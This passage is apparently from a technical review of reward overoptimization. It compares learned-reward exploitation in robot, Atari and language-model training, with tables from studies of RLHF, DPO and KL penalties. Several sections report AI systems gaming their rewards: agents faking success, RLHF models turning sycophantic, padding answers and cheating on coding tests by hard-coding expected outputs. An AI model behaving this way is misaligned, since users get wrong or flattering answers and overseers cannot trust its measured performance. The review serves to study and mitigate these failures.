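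Comparisons include bad play and mark it as worse, whereas expert recordings show only success. The clips also come from the current policy, so the labelled data come to include the new states it reaches. If the agent finds a way to collect false reward, the annotator soon sees clips of it. VICE does something similar by labelling every state the policy visits as a failure, but an annotator can also recognize a new behaviour as a success.

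A comparison shows which outcome is better but not by how much, so a gain of 10 gets the same label against a gain of 1 as against a gain of 9. Annotators may also want something other than the game score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. These errors came from the labels, so they could affect the agent even in familiar states.

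### Freezing the reward

To see how much the fresh comparisons mattered, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward kept changing, although having a finished reward from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

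In those three games, the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed. The agents were good at maximizing the learned reward, so weak reinforcement learning can't explain the result. The annotators' preferences can't explain it either, because the labels came from the game itself.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to imprecise timing in the learned reward, which generally matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If the network gives the reward slightly before the agent picks up a key, for example, the agent could repeatedly approach the key and back away, collecting the reward each time without ever picking up the key. This kind of error could exist even on the training clips, as with the frames of the hand at the drawer, and they did not test whether the exploited states were missing from the clips.

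When the reward kept changing, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Lasting exploitation appeared only when the reward was frozen.

### Rewards that fail a new policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes of such failures. They use "sampler" for the policy that trains alongside the reward and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the finished reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Samplers that trained longer ran better, but relearners trained on the resulting rewards, 50 per setting, earned less true reward.

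With a budget of 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the larger budget left the reward with little information about clumsy movement, which is where every new policy starts. The sampler had already passed that stage, so its own performance did not reveal the problem.

The problem was clearer in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward is for staying in one of the rooms. The sampler mostly stays there, so the comparisons contain little information about the other room, and a single reward network often gave spuriously high rewards in it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five reward networks, every relearner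 did at least as well as its sampler.

The earlier toy calculation shows why averaging helps. With 10,000 unfamiliar states and errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest error averages 1.16, which exceeds the familiar state's score of 1. Averaging the predictions of five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.13 and the average largest error to 0.52. But if the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.8, these fall only to 0.27 and 1.06, so the agent would still usually leave the familiar state.

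In the grid world, a longer-trained sampler did not make relearning noticeably worse, so the HalfCheetah failures may have had a different cause.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, later ran the same kind of retraining test on another type of reward, a flawed hand-written reward with a learned correction. They learned the correction from simulated comparisons, mostly between attempts by the current policy and those by a fixed reference policy. Policies trained from scratch on the corrected reward came close to the best possible performance at controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and giving insulin to a simulated patient.

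They then trained new policies for longer than they had trained policies while learning the correction. Performance stayed steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it declined on the insulin task when training ran much longer. They advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used while learning the correction. This was probably an easier test than McKinney and colleagues', because the hand-written part of the reward applies in every state, including those no comparison covers.

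### How language models learn from comparisons

For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state and the response is the action. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard recipe:

1. Fine-tune a model on prompts with good answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. Generate pairs of answers with it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x. The formula for the probability of each choice is the same as for game clips.
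3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref.

The penalty subtracts β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from the reward for each answer y to a prompt x, where π is the new policy, π_ref is the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy makes each of the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer 5 percent more likely than before, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 4.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.49.

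The penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately. Testing whether it works requires knowing the true quality of the policy's answers at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive.

### Gold and proxy rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the expense of human labelers by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

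They optimized the proxy reward with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the distribution of the selected responses and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold score to 0 at the start. The gold score then follows

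R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a describes the gain from optimizing, and b describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Best-of-n peaks at d = a / (2b), and reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peaks are at d = 2 and d = e³, or about 20.

| d | KL (nats) | Responses needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
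|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.61 |
| 20 | 400 | Out of reach | – | 5.02 |
| 40 | 1,600 | Out of reach | – | 3.11 |

These coefficients are invented, and real ones have to be fitted separately for each method, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning gets better results. The reinforcement learning formula is also invalid very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

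The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment with n up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same amount of improvement or overoptimization. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization pressure. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

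### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. With reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the formula, even a modest fall in b greatly changes the reinforcement learning peak. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves that peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and raises its height from 5.0 to 10.9. The best-of-n peak moves only from d = 2 to d = 2.5, and its height rises from 1 to 1.25.

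A more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any faster, at least across the two sizes compared. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

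In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty and an average of several reward models against three known exploits: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and cheating on coding tests, for example by hard-coding the expected output. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model.

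| Measure | Before RLHF | RLHF | With KL penalty | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.5% |

Both measures reduced all three exploits but left them far above their starting levels. The penalty also reduced the gains in helpfulness and coding, as stopping early would. Beigi and colleagues argue that checking for disagreement between reward models misses some exploits because the models share the biases of their training data. If people in the data tend to prefer answers that agree with them, every reward model trained on it can learn to reward such answers. The Seaquest player that did nothing escaped detection in the same way.

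Fresh comparisons attack the problem differently, and the reinforcement learning formula gives a rough idea of what they are worth. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

At d = 20 in the invented example, using four stages adds 0.25 × 20 × log 4, or 6.9, which raises the gold score from 5.0 to about 12. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short. It is consistent with the results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where regular updates prevented the collapse.

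### How many comparisons a reward needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, and that proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192.

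This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slow pace.

Their theory starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In their model, nobody knows anything about a response that no comparison includes, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of the ones that were compared. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of many responses improves only slowly as their number grows, just as the largest error did in the toy calculation. The expected gain cannot exceed

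σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

With p = 1 and a large enough KL divergence, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data yields 37 percent more reward. The divergence at which the data become the limiting factor rises from about 7 nats to about 13, so an engineer who collects more comparisons can optimize only a little harder.

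The limit levels off as K grows but never falls, so the theory doesn't explain why gold scores decline. Aouad and colleagues also worked with simulated labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. As in the calculation for the drawer policy, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). This relation also works backwards, so any policy implies a reward:

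r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the comparison loss and trains the policy directly on people's choices. The policy never generates answers during training, so it can't search for ones that a faulty reward model overrates.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Loosening the KL constraint first improved the summaries and then made them worse. Under loose constraints, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula.

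The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. Under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so this is consistent with Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which policy size hardly mattered but larger reward models reduced overoptimization.

Part of the explanation is that the comparisons leave the policy underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain a single comparison, in which someone preferred A to B. Consider two policies:

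| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives the preferred answer | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Mostly gives an answer nobody judged | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Under both policies, answer A is ten times as likely as answer B. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both, even though one policy nearly always gives answer C.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training drifts this way in a toy environment where each sequence is a path through a tree with three branches at every step. They trained a small network on one comparison between two sequences. DPO and both related methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, while the compared sequences became less likely.

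### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A process reward model for mathematics scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Its training data usually come from people who mark the first wrong step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, May 2026) trained one without these labels. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks between the steps of several solutions and used the probabilities that an existing language model gave those marks as the training signal. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on human labels for the same solutions.

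The two reward models were equally good at choosing among finished solutions. When each picked the best of eight attempts at a problem, average accuracy was 60.1 percent with the unsupervised model and 60.0 percent with the supervised one. Reinforcement learning then separated them:

| Policy being trained | Supervised reward | Unsupervised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 7 billion parameters | Collapsed within 50 iterations | No sign of exploitation |
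| Maths model, 1.5 billion parameters | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | No sign of exploitation |
| General model, 7 billion parameters | Exploited quickly | Exploited later |

Picking the best of eight corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats, so equal accuracy there was weak evidence of how the rewards would hold up under heavier optimization. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unsupervised reward was more robust. All three policies came from the same model family and were trained with the same method, so the advantage may not hold for other models or training methods.

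### Whether the exploited responses lay outside the data

Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls mainly because the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution. Part of their reasoning is that regressional Goodhart with normally distributed scores and errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. If the scores and errors had equal variances, for example, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy. Since the gold score falls, either the errors have a different distribution or the relationship between the two scores no longer holds.

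They give answer length as an example of a breakdown. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is plausible, and they had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments, but they did not measure how far the overrated responses were from the training data.

Their best-of-n results show that overoptimization can occur without any change to the policy. Best-of-n draws n responses from the original policy, which also produced the responses in the comparisons, and selects the one the proxy scores highest. With n = 147, the selected response may be unusual, but the original policy could already produce it, just as the robot could already open the wrong drawer before it trained on a learned reward.

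McKinney and colleagues' grid world is a more direct test. States that the comparisons barely covered had spurious rewards, and new policies failed until averaging lowered those rewards. In Rafailov and colleagues' tree, probability moves to unseen sequences, but nothing in the tree makes those sequences worse than the others, so it demonstrates the departure from the data but not a loss of true reward.

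With a gold model, researchers could run a fuller test in a language model. They could collect responses with equally high proxy scores, group them by gold score, and measure how far each group lies from the responses in the training comparisons. If the responses with low gold scores are no farther away than those with high ones, leaving the training data probably did not cause the proxy to overrate them.

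## What the cases share with language models and where they differ

Most of the cases come from papers on building better rewards, which describe the failure only briefly. The table compares the cases with the language-model result. Its fifth column records whether anyone measured how far the exploited behaviour was from the reward's training data.

| Case | Reward learned from | What the agent did | Learned score and true result | Distance from data measured? | What helped |
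|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on a coaster | Goal images and failures | Not described | Learned score not reported; 0% success | No | The policy's own states as negatives, plus human answers |
| Beam Rider | 12 ranked games | Played long games for few points | Almost five times a better player's predicted reward, a third of its score | No | Extra training for the reward's features |
| Reaching arm | Ranked robot attempts | Folded its arm and spun | High learned return; 10% success | Yes | Removing irrelevant inputs |
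| Kitchen arm | Logs without actions | Not described | Not reported | No | A density limit or a cap on values |
| Pick and place | Expert videos | Carried an empty gripper to the target | Not reported | No | A grasp check |
| RLBench arms | Expert videos | Stayed still | Not reported | No | Wider frame spacing |
| Chicken hunt | Narrated YouTube videos | Looked at the sky | Learned score not reported; 0% success | No | Cleaner clips and changed labels |
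| Middle drawer | Over a million recordings | Opened the upper drawer | Wrong-drawer failures scored far above average | No | Redrawn frames |
| SOLE-R1 without failure videos | Expert videos and partly reversed copies | Hovered near the object or blocked the camera | High perceived success, low true success | The experimenters removed the failures themselves | Restoring the failures |
| Three Atari games | Comparisons of clips | Not described | Learned reward rose, game score collapsed | No | Fresh comparisons |
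| Two-room grid world | Comparisons of attempts | Often missed the rewarding room | High learned reward in the other room | Yes | Averaging five networks |
| Language model | Comparisons labelled by a larger model | Not described | Proxy score rose, gold score fell | No | Larger reward models and more comparisons |

In some cases the agent reaches unfamiliar states that the reward scores too highly. This happens with the spinning arm, the hovering robots and the grid world, and probably with the kitchen arm and the empty gripper. In other cases the states are familiar, but the agent visits them too often or in an order that no recording contains. Examples are the robot that rests at its starting position and the Beam Rider agent that survives for a very long time without scoring.

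Opening the wrong drawer, which belongs to neither group, is an ordinary failure that the learned reward scores as success. The policy already made this mistake before training. Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after five training runs from their second starting policy. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way before training, 302 succeeded afterwards and 189 opened the wrong drawer.

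Language models show all three patterns. Sycophancy is an ordinary failure. The model that Beigi and colleagues tested was already sycophantic before RLHF, which doubled the rate. Padding an answer adds sentences of a familiar kind, but the amount is unfamiliar.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on unfamiliar responses in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a network to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this network ruled out. They then paired each response produced during training with one from the starting model, and checked whether the proxy and gold rewards scored the same response higher. The two rewards agreed on 75.9 percent of supported pairs and 58.1 percent of unsupported pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent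 agreement.

Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Most of the robot cases lack this kind of measurement. But later responses come from more search, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the search rather than to unfamiliarity.

### The case for one phenomenon

In all of these failures, some behaviour gets the wrong score, the agent searches for high scores, and more searching finds larger errors. This description applies whether the behaviour is text or movement.

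Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested this by applying the language-model setup to simulated robots. They learned rewards from comparisons of recorded clips and started from a cloned policy, one trained to copy recorded behaviour. At every step, a planner drew 256 candidate plans around the cloned policy's own plan, scored them with the learned reward, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. Harder search put more weight on the top-scoring plans.

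| Task | Comparisons | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping | 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 synthetic | 977 | 319 |

When the planner used the true reward for running, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the planner did not cause the problem there. In hopping, harder search lowered the return even with the true reward, because the planner evaluated only the next 20 steps and could not account for falls that came later.

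The worst result came from a reward learned from human labels. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs that were not ties. When the search optimized the resulting reward harder, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone had opened it in 10 out of 10.

Within each task, the true return fell close to a single curve when Bakshi and Bose plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence, the same axis that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses for text. They also sharpened an inequality from language-model theory:

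|true gain − learned gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights those plans. Equal weights give s = 0, and sharing the weight equally among the best k of N plans gives s = √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the learned scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.95 with the true returns. Then σ is about 0.3. Sharing the weight equally among the 128 plans with the highest learned scores gives a learned gain of 0.8 and an s of 1, so the true gain is at least 0.5. Choosing only the highest-scoring plan raises the learned gain to about 2.8, but it also raises s to 16, so the true gain is only guaranteed to be at least −2. The actual result would usually be far better than this worst case, but harder search can remove the guarantee of a positive gain even when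 the reward stays the same.

The exponential reweighting formula carries over as well, since Luo and colleagues note that it also explains how RLHF increases sycophancy.

### What a small error on the data guarantees

A reward model can have low prediction error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best policy available. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for this general result.

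A short calculation shows what data coverage has to do with it. Let ε be the reward's average error over the training data. Suppose that neither the chosen policy nor the best one spends more than C times as large a share of its time in any state as the data do. Each policy's learned score per step is then wrong by at most Cε. Choosing the policy with the highest learned score therefore costs at most

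regret ≤ 2Cε,

since the reward may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

With an average error of 0.01 and a C of 5, the loss is at most 0.1 per step. Suppose one state makes up a thousandth of the data and the network overrates it by 1. This adds only 0.001 to the average error, but the learned reward overrates a policy that stays in that state by 1 per step. If the state is missing from the data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee, even when the average error is zero.

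Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a result of the same kind that starts from a base policy instead of a dataset. Let r be the correlation between learned and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. With each gain in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The χ² divergence compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. It equals the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and a learned gain of 1.5, the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.4 when χ² is 4, but does not guarantee any gain when χ² is 9. The theorem does not apply if the new policy reaches a state that the base policy never reaches, or takes an action that the base policy never takes in that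 state.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The drawer policy's success rate rose, so it did not hack its reward by this definition.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect reward or model ranks some policies wrongly. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that includes some policy and every slight variation of it. It also assumes that the two rewards or models being compared rank the policies in this set differently, and that neither rates them all the same.

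The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise each score. If those directions ever differ, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, so the two scores rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions never differ, the two scores rank all the policies identically. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent these reversals.

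For a finite list of policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is always some imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking, but the reward an engineer has learned may not be one of these. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for models of the environment, even with a finite list.

Leaving the training data matters more for robots than for chat models. When a chat model adds a token, the next state is the existing text plus that token, so no learned model is needed to predict it. A robot that plans with a learned model of its surroundings can exploit errors in that model as well as in the reward. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy planning in such a model will find the transitions that the model's training data covered poorly.

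### Starting from scratch

A language model begins reinforcement learning with a policy that already gives sensible answers, so it starts close to the data its reward was learned from and moves away as training continues. Many of the agents in the table began with random actions, but their rewards were learned from recordings of competent behaviour. These agents therefore started outside the reward's training data and had to learn to reach the recorded states.

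This difference limits what a KL penalty towards the starting policy can do. If the starting policy succeeds with probability p, a policy that always succeeds but otherwise behaves the same way has a KL divergence of −ln p from it. This is 1.8 nats for the drawer policy, which succeeded 17 percent of the time, and 13.8 nats for a random policy that succeeds once in a million attempts. If the random policy finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always uses the exploit has a divergence of 6.9 nats. A penalty weak enough for this agent to learn the task would therefore also let it learn the exploit.

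Yang and colleagues train their agents from scratch, but they mention starting from a cloned policy as one remedy. This helps robots that learn from demonstrations, but it does not remove the problem. The drawer policy started from demonstrations and still opened the wrong drawer more often after training, and Bakshi and Bose's planner searched around a cloned policy that could already open its drawer. Starting from a competent policy seems to change which errors the agent finds. The agent needs to pass through fewer strange states, but it starts with the policy's habitual mistakes, and the reward may favour some of them.

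### Staying near the data or near the starting policy

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems as of 2026 use a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy. Rank2Reward's penalty pulls the robot towards the expert recordings used to train its reward. The two penalties have much the same effect if the reference policy produced the reward's training data, as it did in the experiments with gold rewards, but otherwise their effects can be completely different.

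Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward model scores the two in its data correctly but scores the third far too high. The last two columns show the best policy under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2. The penalty measures divergence from the starting policy in the first of these columns and from the data in the second.

| Answer | Starting policy | Reward's data | Learned score | True value | Penalty towards start | Penalty towards data |
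|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0 |

The starting policy has an average true value of 0.38. Training with a penalty for moving away from that policy lowers the value to 0.18, because the policy already gives answer C often, so the penalty for repeating it is small. Applying the same penalty to moves away from the data instead raises the value to 0.85. But if C really were the best answer, with a true value of 1, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy would lead to the higher value, 0.92 compared with 0.85. A penalty for moving away from the data protects against errors outside the data, but it also gives up any good answers there.

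Dai and colleagues compared the two approaches in a language model. They trained the reward on comparisons from a public collection, so the starting policy had not determined what data the reward learned from. Their method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, much like the density limit in the kitchen. With this method, the gold score rose throughout training for reward models of three sizes. Under an ordinary KL penalty, it began to fall at smaller distances from the starting policy.

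For a robot, staying near a cloned policy also means staying near the demonstrations, but only in familiar states. *XQCfD* (2026) points out that a cloned policy's outputs are undefined outside its data, so a penalty for departing from it may push the robot towards poor actions there. The paper instead uses a network that returns to uniformly random actions in unfamiliar states, so that the penalty favours exploration there.

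*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy during training. In theory, k such stages lead to the same policy as one stage with the penalty divided by k. The learned rewards were roughly equal, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The true reward evidently also depends on the path training takes, which a theory based only on the final optimum cannot capture.

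### Recordings of success and comparisons of attempts

Unlike expert recordings, comparisons include failures, and the SOLE-R1 experiment suggests that this difference is important. But comparisons alone do not solve the problem. The frozen Atari rewards were learned from thousands of comparisons and still failed. Bakshi and Bose's drawer comparisons included noisy attempts by the cloned policy, from good to very poor, but not the plans that the planner would later choose.

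Bakshi and Bose derive how many comparisons would make search safe in a simple case, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people's choices follow the usual probability formula. The number needed grows in proportion to how much more the candidate plans vary than the labelled clips did. If the plans have four times the variance of the clips in some feature, the planner may need four times as many comparisons.

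Labelling the current policy's behaviour may therefore matter more than collecting the labels as comparisons. VICE uses no human comparisons, but it keeps adding the policy's latest states to its training data. A language model whose reward is learned from a fixed public dataset lacks that protection.

### Which states an agent can reach

A language model can write any of the about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, while a robot can reach only the states that physics allows. Limits on reachable states protected the grid-world agent that could not erase its goal, and they also limit C in the regret calculation. The difference is smaller in practice, because a pretrained model gives almost all of those answers a negligible probability.

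A robot's action changes the state in which it acts next, so small changes can add up. A chat model answering a single prompt avoids this problem because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

Suppose a policy steps left or right with equal probability, and training raises the chance of a right step to 55 percent. The KL divergence between the new and old policies is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 steps right of the start, while the old one is rarely more than about 60 steps away in either direction.

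Laidlaw and colleagues found this effect in a simulator of blood glucose. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They compared penalties on actions alone with penalties on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for the best setting of each χ² penalty.

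| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The rewards in these tasks were hand-written, so the results are evidence about the choice of penalty, not about errors in learned rewards. For a chatbot, the two penalties are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as language models act over many turns and use tools, which would make them more like robots in this respect.

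### Measured curves

For text, researchers have plotted true reward against KL divergence for many reward models. For rewards learned mainly from recordings, the nearest equivalent comes from the drawer experiments. Luo and colleagues measured five Robometer runs from their second starting policy at four points in training:

| KL divergence per decision (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
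|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Success was still rising when training stopped, so the table cannot show whether it would have peaked later. The distances also cannot be compared with those for text, which are measured over a whole response instead of one decision. Robometer learned partly from comparisons between recordings and from human grades, so even this curve is not for a reward learned purely from observations.

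Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned and true reward over training time, but not over distance. Bakshi and Bose plotted them over distance, but their rewards came from human or synthetic comparisons. We therefore don't know whether true reward follows the same formulas when the learned reward comes from goal images or expert videos. A researcher could find out by saving a policy at regular intervals and recording its learned reward, true reward and distance from the initial policy. For an agent that starts with random behavior, distance from the recordings would probably be more informative.

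### How severe the errors are

Researchers disagree about whether these errors are a minor problem or a basic obstacle to learning rewards. Optimists expect better reward models to make smaller errors and to give their highest scores to states that are at least close to the ones people want. The language-model results give this view some support, since larger reward models were harder to overoptimize.

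The pessimistic view is that a reward must be accurate even for the state it scores highest, out of all the states the agent can find, which is much harder than being accurate near the training data. When researchers searched for the image that an early classifier rated most dog-like, they did not get a picture of a dog. A reward model that fits its data may likewise score some strange state above any real success, and people would not choose most strange states.

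*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a way to measure how severe exploitation can be when an agent uses a learned model of its environment. It considers cases where one policy earns more reward in the model but another earns more in reality, and limits the smaller of these two differences in reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 1 percent in total. If the agent effectively looks 10 steps ahead, the smaller difference can be at most 0.8 out of a possible total reward of 10. If it looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 50 out of 100. A model error that causes only minor problems over a short horizon can therefore cause a serious failure over a longer one.

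The damage also depends on the task. The robots and game players in the table wasted training time or failed a simulated task, but a glucose controller with the same kind of fault could injure a patient.

### Whether updating comes in time

The usual remedy for exploitation is to keep training the reward as the policy changes, which prevented the lasting collapses in Atari. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies a robot reward that learns from attempts of mixed quality. It reports 15 to 20 percent better performance in unfamiliar conditions when the reward kept learning from the policy's attempts than when it stayed fixed.

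Updating the reward model can help even without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a language model's reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved summaries and chat answers, but reweighting can't add information about kinds of responses missing from the old comparisons.

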